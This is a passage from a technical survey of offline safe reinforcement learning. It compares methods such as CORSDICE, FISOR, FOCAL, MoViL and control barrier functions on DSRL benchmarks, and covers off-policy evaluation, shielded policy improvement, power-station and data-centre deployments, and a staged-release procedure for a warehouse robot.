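CORSDICE compares the estimated cost with the limit, rather than using an upper bound on that cost as COptiDICE does. With the unlucky log of 20 near misses, it would therefore exceed the warehouse limit by a fifth. Like COptiDICE, it produces a full weight, so adding a similar bound looks feasible.

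Kim and colleagues tested CORSDICE on all 38 DSRL tasks. Each cell gives the average normalised reward, with the average normalised cost in brackets.

| | BC-Safe | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.35 (0.68) | 0.48 (1.78) | 0.40 (0.71) |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.49 (0.84) | 0.59 (1.47) | 0.54 (0.77) |
| MetaDrive | 0.45 (0.18) | 0.73 (1.58) | 0.62 (0.85) |
| Tasks within the limit | 30 of 38 | 13 of 38 | 38 of 38 |

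COptiDICE's upper bound did not keep it safe on this wider set of tasks. CORSDICE stayed within the limits, but its reward was only 0.05 higher than BC-Safe's in the first two environments. It did clearly better in driving, where BC-Safe left most of the permitted cost unused.

CORSDICE's perfect safety record partly reflects how the researchers chose the results. They tried several values of α in the simulator and reported the safe policy with the highest reward, or the least unsafe policy if none was safe. Ten of CORSDICE's 38 costs were above 0.9, close enough to the limit that someone without a simulator might well pick a setting that exceeds it. Every method had the same tuning budget, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the claim that CORSDICE is safe on every task.

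Discounting can also let a policy exceed its cost limit. CORSDICE estimates discounted cost, while the benchmark counts every violation equally. The researchers convert the benchmark's limit to a discounted one by assuming that cost accumulates evenly over an episode. Suppose the limit is 10 violations in 200 steps, with γ = 0.99. A policy whose violations all fall in the last 50 steps could commit about 25 of them and still appear to meet the limit.

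A second version, D-CORSDICE, uses a diffusion model of the logged actions. It steers the model towards actions with a high policy correction, generates several candidates, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. D-CORSDICE and FISOR both stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks with tighter limits of 5 or 10. D-CORSDICE earned more reward on average in BulletSafetyGym (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same in SafetyGymnasium.

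## Training by finding the feasible region

Distribution correction finds the best mixture of actions under a limit on average cost, and that mixture can include an action that is certain to cause harm. Suppose the warehouse robot could also rush through the short aisle, for a reward of 20 and a near miss every time. Rushing would gain 14 units of reward over the long aisle per near miss, compared with 13.3 for ordinary short trips. The best policy would therefore rush on one trip in ten and take the long aisle on the rest, for an average reward of 7.4 and an average cost of exactly 0.1.

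A rule that must hold at every step forbids the rushed trip, however rare. It also forbids any action after which a violation is unavoidable. Feasible-region methods therefore learn which states still allow the robot to stay safe, and maximize reward only within those states.

### The worst violation still to come

The idea comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory used to compute the states from which a system can stay out of danger. The classical calculation needs a model of the physics and a grid over all possible states, so it takes too much computation when there are many state variables. Zheng and colleagues adapted it to logged data in their method FISOR.

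The designer first writes a *violation function* h(s), which is positive when state s breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. If the robot must stay at least a metre from workers, h could be 1 minus the distance in metres. The next quantity is the worst violation still to come under the policy that keeps it smallest:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The *feasible region* is the set of states where V*_h is zero or less. Suppose a worker steps out 4 metres ahead of the robot. The rule still holds, with h = −3. But if the robot would stop 0.6 metres from the worker even when braking as hard as possible, V*_h is 0.4 and the state is infeasible. A slower robot that could stop 1.5 metres away would have a V*_h of −0.5, so its state would be feasible.

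Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the robot takes action a first. Unlike CPQ's mask, Q_h can rank actions even when all of them break the rule. In the example, braking scores 0.4 and driving into the worker scores 1.

### Learning the region from logged actions

FISOR learns these values with a backup much like PROCO's, but it uses the next state in the log instead of a simulated one:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\gamma\,m+(1-\gamma)\,h(s),$$

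where m is the larger of h(s) and V_h(s′), and so the worse of the present and the future. The second term ensures that repeated backups converge to a single answer, which approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1.

Ideally, V_h(s′) would be the lowest Q_h of any action in s′. To avoid searching over unfamiliar actions, FISOR reverses the regression from implicit Q-learning:

$$V_h=\arg\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[w\,(Q_h(s,a)-V(s))^2\bigr],$$

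where the weight w is 1 − τ when Q_h is above V and τ when it is below. With τ = 0.9, the safer logged actions count nine times as much as the more dangerous ones. V_h therefore moves towards the value of the safest logged action, and training never evaluates an action outside the log.

The DSRL logs contain costs but no violation function, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 when the cost is zero and to 25 otherwise. In the braking example, this coding doesn't distinguish stopping too close to the worker from hitting the worker, since both score 25.

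### FISOR's policy and its results

Learning the feasible region is the first of FISOR's three parts. The second uses implicit Q-learning to estimate the reward advantage A_r = Q_r − V_r, which is how much better an action is than is usual for its state. The danger advantage is A_h = Q_h − V_h. The target policy multiplies the logged action probabilities by a weight:

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp(\alpha_1A_r)\,\mathbb{1}[Q_h(s,a)\le 0] & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0,\\[2pt] \exp(-\alpha_2A_h) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

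In a feasible state, FISOR gives unsafe actions no weight and gives safe actions more weight the more rewarding they are. In an infeasible state, it weights actions without regard to reward and favours the least dangerous ones. It has no cost limit to set and no Lagrange multiplier.

The third part trains a diffusion model to produce actions in these proportions. Training adds random noise z to a logged action, giving ã, and the network z_θ learns to predict that noise:

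$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(s,a)\,\lVert z-z_\theta(\tilde a,s,k)\rVert^2\bigr],$$

where k is the noise level. Zheng and colleagues prove that including w in this loss is enough to make an ideal model sample from the target policy exactly. At deployment, FISOR generates 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

Neither set of value estimates depends on the policy under training, so errors in the policy cannot feed back into the estimates. For comparison, the researchers adapted an online reachability method that trains the value estimates and the policy together, using a multiplier. The adapted method's average cost on BulletSafetyGym was 17 times the limit.

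They tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, using the same settings throughout. The cost limit was 10 for SafetyGymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. Each cell shows the average normalised reward, with the average normalised cost in brackets.

| | CDT | CPQ | COptiDICE | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.50 (4.31) | 0.02 (10.58) | 0.29 (5.94) | 0.30 (0.35) |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.63 (2.09) | 0.32 (5.28) | 0.55 (7.64) | 0.39 (0.10) |
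| MetaDrive | 0.25 (1.45) | −0.06 (0.24) | 0.63 (10.26) | 0.36 (0.25) |
| Tasks within the limit | 8 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 26 of 26 |

Each part contributed to the result. When the researchers identified the region with an ordinary cost critic instead of Q_h, the average BulletSafetyGym reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, because small errors made most states look unsafe. Giving no weight to actions in infeasible states raised the cost on one navigation task from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit, since the robot never learned how to recover. When a simpler policy replaced the diffusion model, the robot exceeded the cost limit on five of six navigation tasks.

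Still, FISOR does not reach the zero violations it aims for. Its normalised cost of 0.35 on SafetyGymnasium is an average cost of 3.5 per episode. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the remaining violations and offer two explanations. Training can enforce the rule only in logged states, while the new policy may visit others, and the value estimates from a limited log are only approximate. FISOR also earned a reward below 0.1 on four of the 26 tasks, so some of its safety came from achieving very little.

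### A hidden tolerance for risk

There is a third explanation, which applies when outcomes depend on chance. The definition of V*_h takes the worst value along a trajectory, but the regression for Q_h averages over the outcomes in the log. The short aisle ends in a near miss on 30% of trips, so its score, leaving out the small effect of γ, is

$$0.3\times 25+0.7\times(-1)=6.8.$$

This is above zero, so FISOR correctly rules the aisle out. But an action with a probability p of a violation scores 26p − 1, which is zero or less when p is at most 1/26, or about 3.8%. An aisle with near misses on 3% of trips would score −0.22 and count as safe. If it earned the same reward as the short aisle and appeared as often in the log, FISOR would use it almost every time, causing about 30 near misses in a thousand trips. Picking the safest of 16 generated actions would not help, because all 16 would almost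 always be this aisle.

In general, if a violation scores M, the tolerance is 1/(1 + M). Zheng and colleagues chose M = 25 because FISOR worked best when the average V_h was near zero, a condition they could check without running the policy. This is a sensible way to stabilise training, but it doesn't consider how much risk is acceptable. In a separate imitation experiment they used M = 1, which implies a tolerance of 50%. The short aisle would then score −0.4 and count as safe.

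A designer could instead choose the tolerance first and calculate M from it. A tolerance of 10% gives M = 9, and one of 0.1% gives M = 999. No finite M gives a tolerance of zero. Like CPQ's mask, the test applies to each action separately and so never produces a mixture.

Discounting adds a second tolerance, for distant violations. With γ = 0.99, a state that leads unavoidably to a violation still counts as feasible if the violation is 325 or more steps away, because the state's score is below zero. SafetyGymnasium episodes can be longer than that.

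The learned region can also be too small. At the start of a warehouse trip, 80 logged actions have a Q_h of 6.8 and 20 have a Q_h of −1. With τ = 0.9, the regression gives

$$V_h=\frac{0.8\times0.1\times6.8+0.2\times0.9\times(-1)}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}=1.4,$$

so FISOR classifies the starting state as infeasible even though the long aisle is safe. The robot still takes the long aisle, because the infeasible weights strongly favour it. But if a second safe aisle offered more reward, those weights would give the robot no reason to prefer it. Raising τ above about 0.965 corrects the classification in this log, and a log with fewer long trips would need a still higher value.

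Zheng and colleagues observed the same pattern in a navigation example, where lower values of τ shrank the feasible region. They consider this acceptable because a smaller region still leads to safe policies. They also say disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be difficult for FISOR. The warehouse has that kind of problem, but most DSRL tasks involve little randomness.

### FOCAL's gradients and narrower sampling

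FISOR's exponential weights also magnify errors in the critics. FISOR sets α₁ = 3, so overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies the action's weight by about 20. FOCAL, a method by Keswani and colleagues, learns the feasible region as FISOR does but replaces the exponential weights for this reason.

FOCAL's policy is an autoencoder like CPQ's, which rebuilds a logged action a as â. In addition to the usual term that regularises the codes, it minimises

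$$\begin{aligned}\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2-\lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a)\quad&\text{in feasible states},\\ \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a)\quad&\text{in infeasible states}.\end{aligned}$$

Setting the derivative of the first line to zero gives â = a + (λ_r/2)∇Q_r. The policy copies the logged action, then shifts it slightly in the direction that raises the reward critic's estimate. In infeasible states, it shifts the action towards less danger. The loss resembles the one Hu and colleagues used with their sequence model, but each logged step uses only one critic. Nobody therefore has to weigh reward against danger.

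Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of a weighted update grows exponentially with the variance of the advantage error, while the variance of the update in their own method, FOCAL, has a bound that grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. At FISOR's setting, raising the standard deviation of the error from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply the variance of the weighted update by about 780, whereas FOCAL's bound would rise 25-fold. The theorem omits FISOR's cap on its weights, which limits the variance but also gives all actions at the cap equal weight. In experiments on two tasks, a version of FOCAL with capped exponential weights exceeded the cost limit several times during training, while the gradient version stayed below it.

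When choosing an action, FOCAL generates 16 candidates by decoding random codes, whose spread is

$$\sigma_z(s)=\text{clip}\bigl(-V_h(s),\ 0.1,\ 1\bigr).$$

Far from danger, V_h is about −1 and the codes vary widely. Near the edge of the feasible region, their spread shrinks to 0.1 and the candidates stay close to the most typical behaviour. FOCAL then picks the most rewarding candidate with a Q_h of zero or less, or the least dangerous one if none qualifies.

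On a car navigation task, fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gave costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43 times the limit, while the adaptive spread gave 0.80 times the limit with about the same reward. On a running-drone task, the cost was 0.58 times the limit with the adaptive spread and 0.80 with the best fixed one. This second difference is weak evidence for the adaptive spread, since the cost on that task had a standard deviation of 0.38 across training runs.

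FOCAL is also much faster, because it generates an action in one pass instead of removing noise over several. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to make 1,000 decisions on a walking task, including the simulator's time, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. FISOR's 18 milliseconds per decision is fast enough for a robot that acts 20 times a second but too slow for one that acts 100 times a second.

FOCAL met the average cost limit on all 26 tasks tested, but its danger critic made many mistakes. Keswani and colleagues compared the critic's classifications with what happened later in each episode. On three tasks with violations, the critic had classified the action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before or during a violation. It also classified 9% to 32% of safe steps as dangerous across five tasks. On a circling task, a violation followed about one in ten of the actions it had classified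 as safe. Some of these errors may reflect poor choices later in the episode, since the critic's classifications are based on the safest possible actions following. The researchers conclude that FOCAL does not guarantee safety at every step.

FOCAL also discards any logged step where V_h is positive but Q_h is not, because that combination is impossible if V_h is the lowest Q_h. In the warehouse, V_h is 1.4 and the long aisle's Q_h is −1, so FOCAL would discard the 20 long trips, the only ones worth copying. On the one task where the researchers measured this, fewer than 5% of steps met the condition, and keeping them made little difference.

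### Shrinking the set of safe states

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises FISOR because discounting means that its zero threshold is not the true edge of the feasible region. Its own method, MoViL, replaces the scores with yes-or-no answers. It starts with K₀, the set of states that are safe now, and repeatedly removes states:

$$K_{k+1}=K_k\cap\{s:\text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \text{ with certainty}\}.$$

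K_k contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for at least k more steps. If a worker steps out and makes a violation three steps later unavoidable, the state is in K₀, K₁ and K₂ but not in K₃. Under mild conditions, the sets shrink towards the exact feasible region as k grows, without discounting.

To learn each set from the log, MoViL labels a step 1 if it had no violation and led to a state in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A neural network estimates the share of 1s among the logged steps from each state, and a state stays in the set if that estimate is at least 10%. MoViL also keeps any state from which the recorded trajectory stayed safe for long enough.

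The guarantee for this learned version assumes that outcomes do not depend on chance. If the warehouse log contained only short trips, 70% of them would get the label 1, and MoViL would keep the starting state even though no logged action was safe.

MoViL catches this error with a further check on individual actions. It trains two more networks to estimate the probability that an action causes no violation and leads to a state in the final set, and it accepts the action only if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. The short aisle's probability is 0.7, so MoViL rejects it. This 1% tolerance is explicit, unlike FISOR's 3.8%. But it applies at each step, so a robot that took a 1% risk at each of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one violation.

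The proposed actions come from a policy that imitates high-reward, low-cost trajectories. If a proposal fails the check, MoViL compares it with nine variations and takes the action with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action also fails.

The first test was a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. The true feasible region can be computed here, so the test measures errors directly. FISOR wrongly rejected 5.52% of the safe states and accepted no unsafe ones. MoViL wrongly rejected only 0.62% of the safe states but accepted 0.42% of the unsafe ones. FISOR erred only on the side of caution, which suggests that dangerous logged actions affected it more than discounting did, as in the warehouse. If a safety rule must never be broken, MoViL's wrong acceptances may be worse than FISOR's wrong rejections, even though they were less frequent.

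MoViL also met an average cost limit of 10 on 17 DSRL tasks, with average costs of 3% to 4% of the limit. Its average reward was higher than FISOR's on BulletSafetyGym (0.56 against 0.43) and MetaDrive (0.58 against 0.40). FISOR exceeded the limit on one driving task, with a cost of 12.6 per episode. Zheng and colleagues had reported a cost of about 1.25 on the same task, so FISOR's results can differ greatly between research groups.

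### Control barrier functions as filters

MoViL separates the policy from the safety check, and so do *control barrier functions*. A barrier function B(x) is positive in safe states, and the robot may reduce it only slowly as it approaches zero. Given a proposed action u_ref, a filter finds the closest permitted action:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \dot B(x,u)+\kappa_B(B(x))\ge0.$$

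Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and κ_B is an increasing function with κ_B(0) = 0. Suppose B is the robot's distance from a worker minus 1 metre, and κ_B(B) = 0.5B. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away, and at up to 0.25 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres away. If the policy proposes a safe speed, the filter does not change it.

In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) learn B from a log with a backup that mirrors FISOR's, where higher values mean more safety. The filter needs to know how an action changes the state, so they fit a separate model of the robot's motion. In a collision-avoidance task, V-OCBF avoided collisions in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 95.8% for FISOR and 48.9% for imitation without a filter. That figure rose to 99.5% when the filter used the true equations of motion. It fell to 94.6% when they used the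 learned model to train B as well as in the filter, probably because the model made poor predictions for actions outside the log.

Lucky outcomes can mislead this method more than FISOR because it has no Q-function to average each action's outcomes first. Suppose the log contained only short trips, with a safe outcome scoring 1 and a near miss −25. With τ = 0.99, the highest value that Tayal and colleagues tried, the regression would give B = 0.89, close to a perfect score, despite the 30% risk of a near miss. They recognise that chance can make the next state look too safe, and they reduce the problem by using this regression instead of a strict maximum. Their filter can relax the constraint, at a penalty, when no available action satisfies it. They say that this was rarely needed, but that the learned barrier is not a verified guarantee.

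A barrier can also be wrong in states that the log doesn't cover. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, try random actions in a learned model and train B to give lower scores to the states that follow. This pushes the robot away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. In a navigation task with camera images, an imitation policy collided in 36% of runs without their filter and in none with it, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 98% to 86%. They offer no formal guarantee either.

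Tabbara and Sibai's results also show how cautious FISOR can be. On a swimming task with a speed limit, FISOR had a normalised cost of 0.01 but a reward of −0.08, while BC-Safe had a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43. Adding their filter to BC-Safe lowered its cost to 0.03 and kept its reward about the same, at 0.45.

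## Judging the trained policy before it is used

Researchers tested the four families of training methods on different tasks and under different limits, so their results rarely show which method is safer. Two larger comparisons cover several families at once on DSRL, the standard set of logs.

### The four families on one benchmark

Liu and colleagues made the first comparison in 2023, on all 38 tasks. They averaged each score over three cost limits, 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two environments. Keswani and colleagues published the second in 2026, covering 26 tasks under a single strict limit of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. Each cell below gives the average normalised reward over all tasks, with the average normalised cost in brackets.

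| Family | Method | 2023, three limits | 2026, strict limit | Tasks within the strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | BC-All | 0.49 (2.87) | 0.53 (7.02) | 0 of 26 |
| Imitation | BC-Safe | 0.34 (0.72) | not tested | |
| Imitation | CDT | 0.54 (0.99) | 0.49 (2.41) | 10 of 26 |
| Q-learning | BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.56 (2.96) | 0.60 (10.22) | 1 of 26 |
| Q-learning | CPQ | 0.21 (1.79) | 0.09 (5.69) | 12 of 26 |
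| Q-learning | LSPC | not tested | 0.51 (0.97) | 15 of 26 |
| Distribution correction | COptiDICE | 0.46 (2.66) | 0.50 (8.31) | 2 of 26 |
| Feasible region | FISOR | not tested | 0.36 (0.25) | 26 of 26 |
| Feasible region | FOCAL | not tested | 0.46 (0.43) | 26 of 26 |

In 2023, copying only the safe trajectories (BC-Safe) was the most reliable approach, although it still had a cost of 3.38 on one circling task. The Q-learning methods were sometimes unsafe and sometimes too cautious. CPQ, for example, exceeded its cost limits many times over on button-pressing tasks but earned almost no reward on the driving tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute both problems to errors in the cost estimate.

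Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the strict limits on every task. The others sometimes far exceeded them, with costs reaching 40 times the limit for CPQ on a button task, 57 times for BCQ-Lagrangian on a running robot and 24 times for COptiDICE on a swimming robot. LSPC exceeded the limit on 11 tasks, even though its average cost looks safe.

The 2026 comparison leaves out some recent methods. D-CORSDICE, which belongs to the distribution-correction family, met equally strict limits on all 26 tasks in its own tests. COptiDICE's poor scores are therefore weak evidence against the whole family.

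### Why one method has two scores

Much of the rise in cost between the two comparisons is arithmetic. BC-All copies the log and ignores the limit, so a change of limit alters its score without altering its behaviour. For SafetyGymnasium, the 2023 score multiplies the raw cost by

$$\frac13\Bigl(\frac1{20}+\frac1{40}+\frac1{80}\Bigr)=0.029,$$

while the 2026 score multiplies it by 1/10. The same policy therefore scores 3.43 times higher in 2026, and the factor is the same for the other two environments.

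The change of limit doesn't fully explain the difference between the two comparisons. On the 26 tasks that both cover, BC-All's average cost in 2023 was 3.12, which converts to 10.7 under the strict limits, but Keswani and colleagues found 7.02. Differences in code, settings or training runs presumably account for the remaining gap. The conversion doesn't work for methods that use the limit during training, because changing the limit also changes their behaviour.

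The newer table, from 2026, also appears to repeat some old measurements, which makes it less independent. Its CDT scores match those in Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper to two decimal places on all 24 tasks the two papers share, and Kim and colleagues took theirs from the original FISOR paper.

### What the safer methods give up

BCQ-Lagrangian earned more reward than FISOR and FOCAL, but it did so by breaking the limit. It is fairer to compare FISOR and FOCAL with other methods that stayed within the limit. On nine of the 26 tasks, at least one such method earned more than both, so some of their loss of reward was unnecessary. On the swimming task, for example, LSPC had a reward of 0.62 at a cost of 0.62, while FOCAL's reward was 0.13 and FISOR's was −0.04.

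On the two button tasks, only FISOR and FOCAL met the cost limit. Their rewards were between −0.02 and 0.01, about the same as the lowest-reward trajectory in the log, so a company would gain nothing by deploying either policy.

The loss in reward also depends on which trajectories the log contains. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, for three robots with speed limits. It stayed within the cost limit each time, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one robot, fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, and barely changed on the third. A project can do part of this test without a simulator by retraining on a subset of its log and checking whether the policy's choices change much.

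### What the scores leave out

All of these scores come from running the finished policy in a simulator, which a real offline project may not have. Researchers can also use the simulator to choose settings. FOCAL depends on this less than most methods because it uses the same settings for every task. Even so, Keswani and colleagues chose to generate 16 candidate actions per decision after comparing four options on five of the benchmark tasks. On the hopping robot, the reward was 0.50 with one candidate and 0.83 with 16.

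When many policies are tested, an unsafe one can pass by chance and be chosen. Suppose the warehouse trains ten policies, each with a true rate of 0.15 near misses per trip, and tests each on 20 trips. The limit is 0.1 near misses per trip, so a policy passes if it has at most two. Each policy has a 40% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The company would then deploy a policy whose true rate exceeds the limit by 50%.

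"Safe" in these tables also means only that the average cost is within the limit. An average can hide a bad training run, as it did for O3SRL. The tables count one navigation task as safe for FOCAL because its three trained policies had an average cost of 0.65, but the standard deviation was 1.10, so one of them had nearly twice the permitted cost.

The number of test episodes sets a further limit. Keswani and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each of the three policies, or 60 per task. If an episode has a violation with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

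$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}\ \text{ for large } n.$$

Sixty clean episodes are therefore consistent with a violation rate as high as 4.9%. A company would deploy only one of the three policies, and the 20 clean episodes for that policy are consistent with a rate as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes. If one of the 3,000 episodes had a violation, the upper bound would rise to 1.6 in 1,000, and bringing it back down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 episodes in total with no second violation.

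Checking a limit on an average also takes many episodes, especially when the policy's average is close to the limit. The best warehouse policy has a near-miss rate of exactly 0.1, so no number of trips can show that its rate is below 0.1. A policy with a rate of 0.08 needs about 600 trips to have an even chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. A policy with a rate of 0.05 needs only about 100, but it takes the short aisle on just one trip in six and earns 6.67 per trip, compared with 7.33 for the best policy.

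### Estimating cost from the log alone

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The most direct form is *importance sampling*, which gives each logged episode more weight if the new policy would be more likely to produce it:

$$\hat C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Bigr]C(\tau_i).$$

Here n is the number of logged episodes. The product uses only action probabilities, so the method needs no model of the environment and no critic. It requires the old policy's probability of choosing each action, and the log must contain every action the new policy might take. It also fails if the people who made the log acted on unrecorded information.

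The main difficulty is that the product of the ratios varies widely in long episodes. In the warehouse, the ratio is 0.417 for a short trip and 3.33 for a long one. The square of the ratio averages 2.36 over the log, and the data needed grows by this factor with each trip in an episode. For shifts of ten trips, about 5,400 logged shifts would be as informative as one shift driven by the new policy. The company can avoid this problem by weighting single trips, because warehouse trips don't affect one another, but this wouldn't work for a robot whose early decisions affect later danger.

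*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids long products by training a cost critic for a policy that no longer changes. It starts with any Q₀ and repeats the regression

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-c-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_k(s',a')]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The estimated cost is the average of the final Q over starting states and the policy's first actions. This estimate varies less from log to log, and computing it doesn't require the old policy's probabilities. But it depends on a neural network fitting the costs well, and it is still a guess when the new policy takes actions that aren't in the log.

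The evaluation needs data that training did not use. With the unlucky log of 20 near misses, the learner's own critic estimates its policy's cost at exactly 0.1. Estimates from a second log of the same size would average 0.12, the true cost. Reusing the first log would repeat the error that led the learner to choose this policy.

Such estimates can be far off. In Kim and colleagues' tests on three simulated robots, their repaired estimate had typical errors of 9 to 26. Two existing methods of the same general kind had errors of 21 to 163 (DualDICE) and 58 to 90 (IHOPE). They could calculate these errors only because they had a simulator. Without a simulator, a team has to compare several estimators, and agreement between them is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses.

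A *confidence bound* replaces the single estimate with the highest cost that the data leave plausible. COptiDICE builds such a bound into training, but a project can also calculate one afterwards. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version that assumes only independent trips and a known largest cost. For 24 near misses in 80 short trips, it puts the rate below

$$0.3+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 80}}=0.44$$

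with 95% confidence. The robot could then use the short aisle on 23% of trips, for a reward of 6.92, if the long aisle really is harmless. As noted earlier, the 20 clean long trips are too few to establish that. The company would need more long trips or outside evidence, such as a fence that keeps workers out.

### Safe policy improvement with a shield

*Safe policy improvement* starts from an existing policy and changes it only where the data support the change. The aim is a new policy π whose return, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a small amount ζ below the old policy's. SPIBB, a standard method, keeps the old action probabilities wherever the log has too few examples and optimises the rest. "Safe" here refers to reward, so if the old policy is dangerous, as the warehouse dispatchers' was, SPIBB can preserve the danger.

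Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a *shield*, which removes actions before the optimisation starts. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each possible next state from the log, and put an interval around it with half-width √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N)). N is the number of times the log shows that state and action, and δ_T is the permitted error δ divided by the number of possible transitions.
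2. For each action, find the lowest probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This assumes the worst probabilities inside the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards.
3. Block the action unless that probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.
4. Move the old policy's probability from blocked actions to permitted ones, then run SPIBB.

For the warehouse, suppose either aisle could produce a near miss, so there are four possible transitions. With δ = 0.1, the interval's half-width is 0.17 for the short aisle and 0.33 for the long one. If the logged shares are used as the estimates, the worst-case risks are 0.47 and 0.33. At θ = 0.2, the setting for three of the four test problems, the shield blocks both aisles. The method then chooses the long aisle because its risk is closest to the threshold, but the method's guarantee no longer applies.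 The long aisle would need 55 trips without a near miss to pass at θ = 0.2, and 220 at θ = 0.1.

The method assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible. If a fence made a near miss in the long aisle impossible, no interval would be needed, so the guarantee can depend heavily on knowledge from outside the log. The method also needs a finite list of states, so it suits a grid or a small warehouse map better than a robot with continuous joint angles.

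The shield's tolerance applies to each action separately and doesn't account for risks already taken. An action with a 5% risk passes at θ = 0.2 if the robot could be perfectly safe afterwards. A policy that took such an action ten times would have about a 40% chance of at least one violation.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four problems, from a river with 26 states to a Pacman maze with about 118,000. The shield helped most with small logs. In the maze, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On random problems with traps, even shielded policies scored slightly below zero on the smallest logs, which means they sometimes entered a trap. A larger log can weaken the shield, because the intervals shrink and more actions pass the fixed threshold. On some problems, this made the shielded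 version of the old policy perform worse.

### Use in power stations and data centres

Some offline policies have already controlled real equipment. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that four Chinese power stations have adopted to burn coal more efficiently. The system learned from one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. Its reward weighted efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. A single cost combined violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature, with weights that experts chose.

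The records alone covered too few situations, so the researchers trained a simulator on them. They discarded a simulated step if small changes to the input greatly changed the prediction, and they reduced the reward for steps unlike those in the records. They used a single cost critic because taking the lower of two estimates could understate the danger.

The most important safeguard was that the policy only recommended settings, and human operators adjusted the controls. In tests at the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three load levels within about an hour. A gain of 0.5% would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. However, the tests lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours and compared each unit with its own starting point, so other changes during the test could explain part of the gain. The researchers say that operation remained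 safe at all four stations, but such short tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports later, longer tests on the cooling of a working data centre, where changing server loads make temperatures hard to predict. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the system used 14% to 21% less energy for cooling and broke no safety or operating limit. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also evaluated the method in a separate physical test facility.

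This is much stronger evidence than an hour in a power station, but 2,000 hours without a violation are still compatible with up to 13 violations a year, assuming violations occur independently and at a constant rate. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on whether a violation means a slightly warm room or a server failure.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites this result as its example of offline reinforcement learning in a production data centre. It also reports that critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper favours classical optimisation with a physical model, which is easier to inspect. A company should compare a learned policy with such a method and with its current operators before accepting the extra risk.

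### A procedure for staged release

The following tests are ordered so that people are exposed to a new policy only if the tests without people haven't ruled it out. The numbers are for the warehouse.

1. **Set the test in advance.** Write down the limit, the confidence required and the number of trips, and put part of the log aside before training. Split the log by week or operator, so that nearly identical trips don't end up on both sides.
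2. **Train several times.** Use different random starts and different parts of the training log. If the resulting policies disagree about common situations, or if any of them looks unsafe, collect more data instead of picking the best one.
3. **Evaluate on the reserved data.** Use at least two estimators with different weaknesses, and compare the upper bound on cost with the limit. Reject any policy that relies on actions the log doesn't cover, such as crossing the loading bay.
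4. **Test where nobody can get hurt.** Run the policy in a simulator if a good one exists, then in an empty aisle with dummies in place of workers.
5. **Let the policy watch.** Dispatchers keep control while the software records what it would have done. This reveals strange choices and unfamiliar states, but not the results of actions that the dispatchers didn't take.
6. **Let the policy advise.** As in the power stations, people see each recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Record every refusal and the reason for it.
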